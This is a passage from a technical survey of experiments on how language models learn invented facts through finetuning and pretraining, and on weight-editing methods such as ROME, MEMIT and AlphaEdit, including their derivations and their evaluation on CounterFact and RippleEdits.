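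The mistakes support the same conclusion. If a finetuned model gives Munich the animal that stands for Asia, one can translate the mistake back into "Munich is in Asia" and compare it with the probe's answers. The translated mistakes were among the probe's top three answers 21.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when Mehri and Schütze shuffled the wrong answers between subjects. They were among the original model's own top three answers 11.5% of the time, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

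These correlations are less surprising given how similar the two tasks are. The probe learns to sort places into groups from labelled examples, and it would do just as well if the groups were called crab and zebra instead of Europe and Asia. The finetuned model learns to sort the same places into the same groups. The experiment therefore compares a very simple learner with a very large one, and the large one mostly fails where the simple one does. This result is still informative, because the finetuned model could have retrieved the continent it already knew for Munich and looked up the animal for that continent. In that case, recall should have been the better predictor. Instead, finetuning seems to build mainly on groupings that can already be read from the vectors.

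#### What the model brings to a new fact

Inventing a fact ensures that the model has not already learned it, but some invented facts may still be easier for it to use than others. A score on a generalization test therefore reflects both the update and the earlier knowledge that the question draws on.

A model finetuned on the invented fact that Tomasz Velderin lives in Hanoi may correctly answer which language his neighbours speak but not how high his city lies above sea level, even though both answers depend on the same learned fact. Asking the model directly about Hanoi may not explain the difference, because it could know the city's elevation but store it in a form that finetuning can't build on. Mehri and Schütze did not test two-hop questions, so we don't yet know whether linear readability predicts success on them too. Fitting a probe for each relation before training would test this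 with little compute.

For the same reason, an overall score for how well models generalize from finetuned facts means little without the list of questions used to measure it. Comparing two ways of updating a model is safer. If both start from the same model, teach the same invented facts and are tested on the same questions, the model's earlier knowledge is the same for both, so any difference in scores has to come from the update.

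## How far finetuning resembles pretraining

Researchers who finetune models on invented facts usually want to know how models learn facts in general, but models learn most facts in pretraining. Berglund and colleagues chose finetuning because they thought it resembled pretraining. The two use the same loss, but most other conditions differ, and several studies have measured how much some of these differences matter.

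### What differs between them

A single fact makes up a tiny part of any pretraining update. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) worked with OLMo, which was pretrained on batches of 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 4 million tokens of mixed text per step. In a finetuning run on the twenty invented residents, every sentence in the batch is about one of the same twenty cities. A change that makes those cities more likely after any name would lower the loss in finetuning, but in pretraining it would raise the loss on the rest of the batch.

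Finetuning also differs from pretraining in timing. A pretraining corpus may mention a minor fact a few times, billions of tokens apart, while finetuning often repeats it many times within minutes. Experimenters usually test the model right afterward, before other training can weaken what it has learned.

Finetuning normally resets the optimizer, the program that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, the usual choice, keeps running averages of past gradients, and these start again from zero. The learning rate also changes. Feng and colleagues finetuned OLMo-7b at a rate of about 0.000003, roughly a thirtieth of its pretraining rate after 1.5 trillion tokens. Many experiments also start from a chat model, which has had further training in answering users. That training has already strongly shaped how the model answers questions, which may affect whether it gives a new fact when asked.

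### Invented passages in a real pretraining run

Chang and colleagues removed most of these differences by adding invented text during pretraining. They had GPT-4 write 120 Wikipedia-style passages about things that do not exist, such as a government of Mars led by a statesman called Zorgon. They took OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters from three points in pretraining, after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and resumed training with the original data, optimizer state and learning rate schedule. Every 100 steps, they replaced a small part of the batch with invented passages.

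The models were trained on 40 of the passages ten times in the same words, another 40 ten times in different words, and the last 40 only once. Ordinary training then continued for 1,500 steps. The researchers tracked the log-probability of the final phrase in sentences copied from the passages, reworded versions of those sentences, and new sentences meant to require combining several statements. Even this last test seems to measure recall more than generalization. In one example, the model has to complete a sentence about the Zorgon government launching an "interplanetary digital initiative", which the passage says almost outright.

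#### Small gains that fade

After each exposure to a passage, the tested phrases became more likely, peaked within 50 steps, and then became less likely. The peak came late because the optimizer spreads a gradient's effect over the following steps. In these runs, the gradient's weight in the running average was multiplied by 0.9 at each step, so about half a percent was left after 50 steps. The gain was largest for copied sentences and smallest for sentences that combined statements. The first exposure gave the largest gain, and later exposures gave roughly equal gains. Models in pretraining therefore seem to learn a fact through many small gains, each partly fading before the next.

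The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one. But models trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than models trained on 170 billion, even when Chang and colleagues used the same learning rate for all of them. This suggests that a model learns a new fact late in pretraining much as it did earlier, which supports using finetuning as a stand-in for pretraining.

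To describe forgetting, let $\ell_0$ be the log-probability of a phrase before the first exposure, $\ell_{\text{peak}}$ its value at the peak after the last one, and $\ell_t$ its value $t$ steps later. The share of the gain that remains is

$$R(t) = \frac{\ell_t - \ell_0}{\ell_{\text{peak}} - \ell_0},$$

and the measurements fit the rule

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}.$$

With $a = 0.25$, a model loses a quarter of the original gain between steps 10 and 100, and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000. (Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but in their formula the remaining share falls in a straight line against the logarithm of time.)

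#### Repetition and batch size

The table gives $a$ for the 7-billion-parameter model after 500 billion tokens. A higher $a$ means faster forgetting. For the last two columns, the researchers cut the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128.

| Test sentence | Same words, large batch | Reworded, large batch | Same words, small batch | Reworded, small batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
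| Reworded | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Combining statements | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

With the large batch, the model forgot more slowly when it had seen each passage reworded rather than repeated word for word. Chang and colleagues offer this as a reason removing duplicates from pretraining text improves models. However, the advantage disappeared with the small batch, and the 1-billion-parameter model at the same stage forgot reworded passages at least as fast as repeated ones. Each condition also used a different set of 40 passages, so some of the difference may come from the passages themselves. Rewording helped more clearly during learning, where it nearly closed the gap between copied and reworded test sentences.

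The small batch, which is closer to finetuning, produced larger gains per exposure but mostly faster forgetting. If one extends the fitted lines to zero, the gain on copied sentences from repeated passages lasts for about 105 billion tokens with the large batch and 2.8 billion with the small one. Most of this difference arises because each small batch contains a sixteenth as many tokens. Counted in steps, the gain lasts for about 25,000 with the large batch and 11,000 with the small one, both far more than the researchers ran.

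The small-batch runs also restarted the optimizer, which could have caused the faster forgetting. This seems unlikely, because when Chang and colleagues kept the optimizer state in another set of small-batch runs, the same model forgot copied sentences at nearly the same rate (0.30, compared with 0.31 after a restart). Restarting made the first steps unstable, and the models gained little from the passages they saw only once, at the start. A short finetuning run may be mostly such steps, though its lower learning rate should make them less unstable.

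These results suggest that a model tested immediately after finetuning is near its peak. Chang and colleagues propose that pretraining has a threshold below which a model encounters a fact so rarely that each gain fades before the next exposure, and it never learns the fact, however long it trains. If so, a model could learn a fact perfectly in finetuning that it would never learn from ordinary text, where the fact appears too rarely. Chang and colleagues did not test this directly, and they measured only probabilities, so it is unclear how large a gain a model needs to give the right answer.

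### Learning the facts or the style

Another way to make finetuning more like pretraining is to mix the invented text with ordinary text. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) did this in *FICTIONALQA* with about 100 invented events. GPT-4o wrote a structured fact sheet for each event and then described it in news articles, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. The researchers kept the events plausible, unlike Chang and colleagues, whose passages included interstellar travel and Martian politics. They also tried to remove questions that GPT-4o could answer without the documents.

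Llama and Gemma base models were trained on batches with 5% invented documents and 95% web text. The models never trained on the questions, but their accuracy on multiple-choice versions rose, and larger models improved more. Training on web text alone did not produce this gain.

To check whether the models had learned the events, Kirchenbauer and colleagues kept about a third of them out of training and asked about those too. Llama-3.1-8B gave these percentages of correct answers, with four options per question:

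| Questions about | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the training text | 31.9 | 45.3 |
| Events left out of it | 30.5 | 43.4 |

The model improved by 13.4 points on events it had read about and by 12.9 points on events it had not. Since these gains are nearly equal, the model seems to have learned mostly what this kind of fiction is like, including what sort of answers its questions have, rather than facts about the particular events.

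Part of the improvement came from flawed questions. Almost a third of them included an absurd option, "Western and Eastern". Of the questions the model newly got right, it had previously chosen this option in 26% of those about trained events and 30% of those about left-out events. The two groups still improved by similar amounts when the researchers excluded these cases. Overlap in words and names between the documents also did not explain which questions about left-out events the model learned to answer.

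The models did learn something about the events, because their loss on held-out documents fell slightly further when the training text included other documents about the same events. The multiple-choice test was too weak to separate this learning from the general effect. Training a second copy of the model on redrawn pairs, as in the example of the twenty residents, would separate them. Feng and colleagues' random pairing of names and cities similarly guards against confusing the two, because a model can't work out from the style which of twenty cities belongs to Grace Miller.

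The proportion of ordinary text also mattered. Kirchenbauer and colleagues report in a footnote, without figures, that when half or all of the training text was fiction, their models only memorized it word for word and never improved on held-out documents. This pattern can't be a general rule, because Feng and colleagues trained only on invented sentences, and their models could still draw conclusions from them.

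Training on the fact sheets improved the answers least, although the models fitted the sheets almost perfectly. A list of plain statements may therefore be a poor way to teach facts. But the set of fact sheets was much smaller than the set of documents, so training repeated each sheet far more often than each document. The researchers did not control for this.

### Models trained from scratch on biographies

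An experimenter who trains a model from scratch controls all of its training data. *Physics of Language Models* describes GPT-2 and Llama models trained this way on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography has six sentences, which give the person's date and city of birth, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. The experimenters then finetuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The finetuning taught the models how to answer questions, but they could only have learned the tested facts from the biographies.

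#### Memorizing a text without being able to answer

When each person had only one biography, the models could reproduce it almost perfectly but could answer few questions about it. The results for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters depended heavily on how the biographies varied:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7 |
| Five wordings, sentences always in the same order | 41 |
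| One wording, sentences in five random orders | 70 |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6 |

More parameters and more repetitions didn't solve the problem. After 1,350 passes through the data, a model with 682 million parameters still failed on people with a single biography.

The explanation appears to be which words in the biography the model associates with the fact. A nearly linear classifier tried to predict each detail from the model's final-layer vectors at different points in the biography. With a single biography per person, it got the employer right only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name. With five reworded and shuffled biographies, it was nearly always right as soon as the person's name had appeared. A model trained on the same six sentences in the same order can predict the employer from everything before it, such as the birthday and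 the university, but a question contains only the name. Birth dates support this explanation, because they always came directly after the name in the unshuffled biographies, and the model got 33% of them right.

This agrees with Feng and colleagues' finding that, after finetuning, the useful part of a new fact was in the change at the person's name. It also shows why a very low training loss is weak evidence of learning. Finetuning on sentences that contain only a name and one fact avoids this problem, because the name is the only cue to the fact.

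Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, found a related failure by mathematical analysis. In their simplified model, each training sentence consists of some context, a subject, a phrase such as "was born in", and the answer. The model learns to depend on the phrase, which is missing from the later questions. Finetuning can make the question format trigger the answer instead, but only if the finetuning facts cover enough of the phrases from pretraining. This is easier when each fact has appeared in more wordings, and harder when there are more possible wordings overall. Each sentence contains only one fact, so its position among other facts can't be the cause here, and variety of wording can matter by itself. The model has only one layer and treats all words as unrelated, so the result shows a possible mechanism but doesn't establish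 what happens in a real network.

A pretrained model may not need five versions of every new fact. *Physics of Language Models* reports that giving varied biographies to only some of the people also helped the model answer questions about the others, who had a single biography each. Adding questions about half of the people to the original training had a similar effect, and the model then correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. An ordinary pretrained model has already read varied text about many people, and many questions with answers, so it may be able to attach a new fact to a name after reading one sentence, which a model trained from scratch could not do.

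#### A plateau before the facts

Pretraining may also have early stages that finetuning never repeats. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) adapted the biographies so that a model never read the same one twice, and tested it on each person using wordings it had not seen for them. Their main model had 8 layers and 44 million non-embedding parameters.

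The model learned in three phases. First, it quickly learned how common each answer was, such as which cities were frequent birthplaces. Its loss then stayed almost level, at the best value possible using only these frequencies, without information about any individual. It began to learn who was born where only after this plateau, which lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

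The loss barely moved during the plateau, but the attention layers were learning to attend to the person's name when predicting a detail such as a birthplace. Until they do, the error from a wrong birthplace is spread over irrelevant words and hardly reaches the name. Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by training a new model with its attention patterns replaced by those of a model that had already passed the plateau, and the new model had no plateau.

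A language model has presumably built this machinery long before anyone finetunes it. If the relevant attention patterns were in place before 170 billion tokens, that could explain why Chang and colleagues found no improvement between 170 billion and 1.5 trillion. Finetuning would then be a reasonable model of how facts are added late in pretraining, but it can't show how a network first becomes able to learn them.

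#### Teaching new people to a trained model

Zucchet and colleagues next finetuned their trained model on new people. Within the first few hundred steps, it lost much of what it had learned about the original people and learned very little about the new ones. It lost more when there were more new people. It learned the new facts with longer training. Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced how much it had lost by the end, but did not prevent the initial drop.

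The attention patterns hardly changed, so the damage was probably in the MLP layers. A small network with one hidden layer and no attention showed the same behavior on a simple association task. This fits the idea that new keys and values interfere with old ones that share the same weights.

Nothing about these new people contradicted what the model had learned, which limits the claim by Clemente and colleagues that new facts do little harm. One likely reason the outcomes differ is that the new facts were so similar to the old ones. The biography model had learned only six kinds of fact about people, and finetuning added more of the same six kinds. Finetuning on a subset of the old people caused no such loss, so further training is not harmful in itself.

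### What changes the result of finetuning

Finetuning does not seem to behave like a short piece of pretraining. Models learn many of their facts from encyclopedia articles in pretraining, but Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, found that such articles are poor training text for finetuning. They made nearly 700 finetuned versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash with LoRA, and varied the format of the training text, the kind of fact, the number of facts and the test. They kept the amount of text per fact about equal across formats. They used only test questions that the original model answered correctly five times out of five with the information in its prompt.

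Training on questions and answers gave the best or nearly the best results on every test except reasoning. Wikipedia-style articles were among the worst formats, and did worse than questions and answers even on filling in a gap in an article, a test that should have favored them. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models have trouble retrieving a fact from the middle of a long document, but did not test this. The results with single biographies suggest a similar cause, since a fact in a long article also follows many other facts that can serve as cues. The articles were also not quite like pretraining text, since the one in the published example is a chatbot's answer to a user.

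Other choices also had large effects:

- Models learned numbers less well than facts about categories. Their wrong numbers usually had the right order of magnitude, so they might say that a campaign had 912 donors instead of 578.
- Accuracy fell steadily as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, although the researchers increased the training text in proportion.
- Models were poor at using new facts in multi-step reasoning, even after training on examples of such reasoning.

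Whether the facts were about real or fictional things made little difference. This suggests that made-up subjects are not unusually hard or easy to learn about. The experiments did not test contradictions, which Zhao and colleagues took care to avoid. They state that their experiments give no direct insight into pretraining.

These effects are so large that it is risky to generalize about what finetuning can do. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues finetuned Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about sports and weather in 2024, and it answered only 11% of questions about them correctly. The articles were long and full of numbers, and the training contained no questions. Feng and colleagues also finetuned a model on new facts, but theirs were twenty single sentences, and the model recalled all of them. Neither test measured how well a model would have learned the same text in pretraining.

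### Side effects

Finetuning on new facts can also affect answers about old ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, reported that models trained on facts they did not know gave more wrong answers about facts they did know. The biography experiments later suggested two reasons, interference in the MLP layers and overconfidence. As soon as the models of Zucchet and colleagues began to learn about individuals, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people they had never read about. Finetuning on new people therefore has to undo confident but baseless predictions.

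However, the new facts do not cause every decline in performance during such training. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that their models became worse at predicting the answers to real trivia questions while training on the mixture with 5% fiction, but the models declined to a similar degree in a control run on web text alone. Without that run, the researchers could have mistaken an effect of further training for an effect of the fiction.

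Minder and colleagues (2025) reported that finetuning on a narrow dataset leaves readable traces in a model's activations, the vectors it computes while processing text. If finetuning on invented residents shifts these vectors for all kinds of text, part of what an experimenter finds inside the network may be a general signal about the topic. A second copy of the model, finetuned on redrawn pairs, helps here too, because both copies should carry the same general signal.

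### What carries over to pretraining

Findings that follow from the loss itself are the most likely to hold in pretraining. The Reversal Curse is one example. Its proposed cause applies to both kinds of training, so it should also occur when pretraining text states a fact in only one order. But ordinary text states many facts in both orders, so the near-zero scores on invented celebrities probably overstate how often the failure affects a pretrained model. Chang and colleagues could have checked this directly by including reversed sentences in their tests, but they did not.

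The failure to combine two invented facts is less likely to carry over to pretraining if Balesni and colleagues are right about its cause, because pretraining text would eventually use a name both as an answer and as a subject. A finetuning run that ends as soon as the model can recall the facts gives it little opportunity to connect them.

Quantitative results carry over least well from finetuning to pretraining. How many repetitions a model needs, how long it remembers a fact and how much other knowledge it loses all depend on the batch, the spacing of the repetitions and the surrounding text. If a model learns a fact after 30 sentences under one finetuning recipe, that number may not hold for pretraining.

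An experimenter can bring the recipe closer to pretraining with moderate extra effort. In the example of the twenty residents, she has 600 sentences about where they live, so keeping them to 5% of the training samples requires 11,400 samples of ordinary text. She can spread the sentences about Tomasz Velderin over the whole run, and word them differently so that his name is the only reliable cue to his city. After the last of these sentences, she can continue training on ordinary text alone and test the model again to see how much of the gain survives. If she starts from an OLMo checkpoint, she can also restore the optimizer state.

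In this design, training on ordinary text penalizes changes that would make the twenty cities more likely everywhere, and it lets the model forget between exposures. She still needs the second copy with redrawn pairs to tell whether the model has learned the style or the facts. She should also train a copy on the ordinary text alone, to see which changes would have happened anyway.

Even with this design, she can't study how a network first becomes able to learn facts. For that, she has to train a model from scratch. For most other questions, she can place the facts in a resumed pretraining run, which is feasible for a university laboratory. Chang and colleagues report that one run of 2,500 steps took about three days on eight A100 GPUs.

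## Computing the weight change directly: ROME and its successors

In finetuning, the gradient determines which layers store a new fact. With ROME, the experimenter chooses one MLP layer and calculates the weight change that maps the subject's key to a value for the new object. Meng and colleagues built the method to test a hypothesis about where GPT models store facts.

### Finding a layer by causal tracing

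The hypothesis came from causal tracing, a method that hides the subject from the model and then tests which repairs bring the answer back. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the experimenters save every internal vector. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer, which usually makes the model lose the answer "Seattle". In the third, they add the same noise but put back one saved vector $h$, at one token and one layer. The indirect effect of that vector is the probability of the correct answer $o$ that it recovers:

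$$\text{IE}(h) = P(o \mid \text{noise, } h \text{ restored}) - P(o \mid \text{noise}).$$

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that the 48-layer GPT-2 XL completed correctly. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. As expected, restoring a vector in the last layers just before the answer helped a great deal. But restoring a single vector at the subject's last token also helped, raising the probability by an average of 8.7 percentage points at layer 15. The MLP layers seemed to matter most there, since restoring only their outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

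Restoring the output of one MLP layer had almost no effect, so the figure of 6.6 comes from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once and doesn't point to a single layer. The decisive token isn't always the last one in the subject. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, it was in "Mitsubishi". Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers together add a subject's properties to its vector, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any one of these middle layers could hold any given fact, and tested this by trying to write facts into layer 18, near the centre of the effect.

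### The key and the value

ROME changes the second matrix of the chosen MLP layer, $W_{\text{proj}}$, here called $W$. The key $k^*$ is the vector that reaches this matrix when the model processes the last token of the subject. It varies with the preceding text, so Meng and colleagues average it over short random openings. Without the openings, ROME's overall score in their main test fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

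To find the value $v^*$, they treat the layer's output at that token as a free vector $z$ and adjust it by gradient descent, leaving all the weights alone. For a prompt $p$ such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a new object $o^*$ such as Paris, and random openings $x_j$, they minimize

$$L(z) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big),$$

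where $P_z$ is the model's prediction when the layer outputs $z$. The first term is the ordinary loss on the new answer. The second measures how far the predictions after $p'$, "The Space Needle is a", move away from the original ones, and it is there so that the Space Needle doesn't stop being a tower.

The search takes at most 20 steps and stops early if $L$ falls to 0.05. For $L$ to get that low, the model has to give the new answer a probability of about 95%, much higher than the 27% it gave on average to facts it already knew. The search could also find a $v^*$ that makes the word "Paris" likely without representing Paris as a place, since such a vector would satisfy the first term just as well.

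### Deriving the weight change

The new matrix $W'$ has to map $k^*$ to $v^*$ and should otherwise behave as before. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys the layer receives on ordinary text, and let $V = WK$ be its current outputs. The problem is then

$$\text{minimize } \lVert W'K - V \rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad W'k^* = v^* .$$

With $W' = W + \Delta W$, the quantity to minimize becomes $\lVert \Delta W K \rVert^2$, the total change in the layer's outputs on ordinary text. The standard way to handle the condition is to add it with a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$:

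$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \Delta W K \rVert^2 - \Lambda^{\top}\big((W + \Delta W)k^* - v^*\big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\Delta W$ to zero gives $\Delta W\, C = \Lambda k^{*\top}$, where $C = KK^{\top}$. If $C$ has an inverse, then

$$\Delta W = \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}.$$

Substituting this into the condition $W'k^* = v^*$ determines $\Lambda$, and the result is ROME's formula:

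$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}k^*} .$$

The vector $v^* - Wk^*$ is the gap between the output the experimenter wants and the one the layer gives now. The rest of the formula decides how much of this correction other inputs receive. For another key $x$, the share is

$$\frac{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}x}{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}k^*},$$

which is 1 for $k^*$ itself. In a gradient step on one token, the correction spreads according to the plain overlap $k^* \cdot x$. ROME changes how it spreads by inserting $C^{-1}$.

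The matrix $C$ measures how heavily ordinary text uses each direction in the space of keys. For a direction $d$ of length 1, $d^{\top}Cd$ is the sum of the squared components of all the keys along $d$. Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ once for each layer by running random Wikipedia articles through the model and collecting 100,000 keys from all kinds of tokens, not only names. $C$ therefore protects the directions that Wikipedia text uses often, but gives no special protection to individual facts. If another tower's key closely resembles the Space Needle's, most of the correction will apply to that tower too.

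### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that keys and values have only two components and that $W$ is the identity matrix, so the layer returns whatever it receives. Let

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k^* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v^* = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Ordinary text uses the first direction more heavily than the second. The gap is $v^* - Wk^* = (1, 0)$. Dividing each component of the key by the matching entry of $C$ gives $C^{-1}k^* = (0.25, 1)$, and the denominator is $0.25 + 1 = 1.25$. The new matrix is

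$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{1.25}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 0.8 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The edit produces the target value exactly, since $W'k^* = (1.2 + 0.8,\ 1) = (2, 1)$. The output for a key in the common direction, $(1, 0)$, moves by 0.2 to $(1.2, 0)$, while the output for a key in the rare direction, $(0, 1)$, moves by 0.8 to $(0.8, 1)$.

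Without $C$, the formula would move both outputs by 0.5. If each squared movement is weighted by how heavily text uses that direction, ROME's total disturbance is $4 \times 0.2^2 + 1 \times 0.8^2 = 0.8$, compared with $4 \times 0.5^2 + 1 \times 0.5^2 = 1.25$ for the even split. However, ROME changes anything the model stores in the rare direction more than the even split does.

### Many facts at once: MEMIT and AlphaEdit

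ROME writes one fact at a time. MEMIT, which *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced, writes thousands together. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the main difference as one of strictness. ROME demands that the new fact hold exactly, while MEMIT treats an error on the new facts as one more cost to minimize. If $K_1$ contains the new keys and $V_1$ the new values, MEMIT minimizes

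$$\lVert (W + \Delta W)K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta W K \rVert^2 ,$$

and the solution, as *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives it, is

$$\Delta W = (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^{\top}\,(C + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}.$$

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. For GPT-J, *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) lists layers 3 to 8, with $C$ multiplied by 15,000. This factor would cancel out in ROME's formula, but in MEMIT's it controls the trade-off between fitting the new facts and preserving the old outputs.

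AlphaEdit protects old outputs more strictly. *AlphaEdit* (2024) introduced the method, and Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, explain its main step. It looks for directions that the keys of preserved knowledge hardly use and allows changes only there. To find them, it decomposes $K_0K_0^{\top}$, where $K_0$ holds the preserved keys, into singular vectors, each with a number for how heavily the keys use that direction. It keeps the vectors whose number falls below a small threshold, puts them in a matrix $U$ and forms the projector $P = UU^{\top}$. Any change of the form $\Delta P$ then satisfies

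$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 \approx WK_0 ,$$

because $P$ removes almost everything in the preserved keys before $\Delta$ can act on them.

The two-dimensional example shows how the methods differ. The AlphaEdit case assumes a threshold between 1 and 4, so that the method can change the weights only in the rare direction, and leaves out a further penalty that keeps the change small.

| Method | Output for $k^*$ (target: 2, 1) | Movement in the common direction | Movement in the rare direction |
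|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | (2, 1) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| MEMIT, one layer | (1.56, 1) | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| AlphaEdit | (2, 1) | 0 | 1 |

MEMIT moves the output a little over halfway to the target, because in this example preserving the old outputs matters as much as storing the new fact. AlphaEdit makes the whole correction in the rare direction and changes nothing in the common one.

AlphaEdit's guarantee covers only the knowledge used to compute $P$, and AlphaEdit doesn't update $P$ after each edit, so another term in its objective has to protect earlier edits. Lyu and colleagues point out that this term grows as edits accumulate, which makes it harder to learn a new fact without losing old ones. Their method removes the directions used by each edit from $P$ before making the next one. They report stable results for up to 10,000 edits, though each edit presumably leaves less room for later ones.

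### What does not follow from an edit

ROME did well on CounterFact, the dataset Meng and colleagues created to test it. They counted an edit as successful if the new object became more probable than the old one. Across 7,500 false facts, ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL succeeded on 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of rewordings. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the correct object was more probable than the new one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing.

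They also saw hints of generalization in the text the edited models wrote. After an edit that placed Liberty Island in Scotland, one model wrote that the island's surroundings included Loch Lomond. But they selected this example, and another in the same set is less convincing. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

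Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested the consequences systematically in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. Their dataset, RippleEdits, contains 2,000 facts recently added to the Wikidata database, 1,000 altered facts about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 about popular ones. The recent facts most closely resemble invented facts because the models could not have seen them in training, although some may replace an older answer.

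For each edit, they used Wikidata and hand-written rules to generate about 19 to 27 questions, with answers at most two steps from the edited fact. They evaluated only edits that had succeeded on the direct question, and only test questions whose original answers the model had known before. GPT-2 XL gave these percentages of correct answers, averaged over the three sets:

| Question | Example after giving the musician Prince a new sibling | ROME | MEMIT |
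|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Who is the new sibling's sibling? | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Edited fact, then a known one | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Known fact, then the edited one | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Unrelated fact about the subject | Who is Prince's mother? | 37.6 | 39.1 |

The last row is the most worrying. The model answered these questions correctly before the edit, and the edit should not have changed its answers, but afterwards it got more than 60% of them wrong. CounterFact's specificity test misses this damage because its prompts are about other subjects.

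The models did much better when the question used another name for the same subject, answering at least 86.8% correctly in every setting. These questions raised the averages over all question types, which still ranged from only 38 to 66% across the edited models. Questions about logical consequences were harder when the subject was popular. GPT-J edited with ROME answered 53.8% of them correctly for the random facts and 5.5% for the popular ones.

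Cohen and colleagues examined 200 questions that each of three models got wrong after a ROME edit. The models gave the original answer in only 20.5 to 27% of these cases. In the rest, they said the answer was unknown or a mystery, or gave a wrong or unrelated answer. An edit therefore often disrupts the old chain of facts without creating a working new one.

Putting the new fact in the prompt after "Imagine that" worked better than changing the weights. It beat ROME by more than 10 percentage points on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. These models could therefore draw many of the conclusions when the fact was in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues later found the same for facts used in finetuning.

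Some of the expected answers are debatable, however. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, moving Rome from Italy to France should change the language spoken there. But a city can change countries and keep its language, so a model that still answers "Italian" is not clearly wrong. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* later described this problem of unclear consequences, which is more likely to affect the 2,000 altered facts in RippleEdits than the recent ones.

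### Overfitting to the edited prompt

An edited model may also give the new answer to the wrong question. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, edited Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with MEMIT and then asked about a different property of the same subject. In 70 to 75% of cases, the models gave the edited answer a higher probability than the correct one. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris might give "Paris" a higher probability than the architect's name when asked who designed the Space Needle.

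When the question kept the property but changed the subject, the rate was only 18 to 21%. Ye and colleagues call this virtually no overfitting, which seems to understate it, but the contrast shows that the edit attaches the new answer to the subject more than to the combination of subject and property.

The method makes this likely. The key comes from the subject's last token, before the model has processed the part of the prompt that specifies a property, so the same value has to work for every question about that subject. However, the search optimizes the value for only one prompt. The second term in ROME's loss protects only what the subject is, not other facts such as the Space Needle's architect or height.

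Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, measured how much probability edited models assign to their new answers. The original GPT-2 XL gave correct objects an average probability of 0.045. After editing, it gave the new objects an average of 0.87 with ROME and 0.61 with MEMIT. Llama-3.2 with 3 billion parameters gave tiny probabilities to both kinds of answer, but they were still about eight times higher after ROME. An edited fact therefore differs from a typical stored fact, even when the model reproduces it correctly.

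Ye and colleagues argue that an update based only on the edited statement does not determine how a model should answer other questions. Many different weight changes would produce the new answer, but they differ in their other effects. Finetuning on a single sentence has the same problem. In both cases, the resulting change depends on the method and the model's prior state. With ROME, the experimenter determines more of the result than in finetuning, by choosing the layer, the token and the loss for $v^*$.

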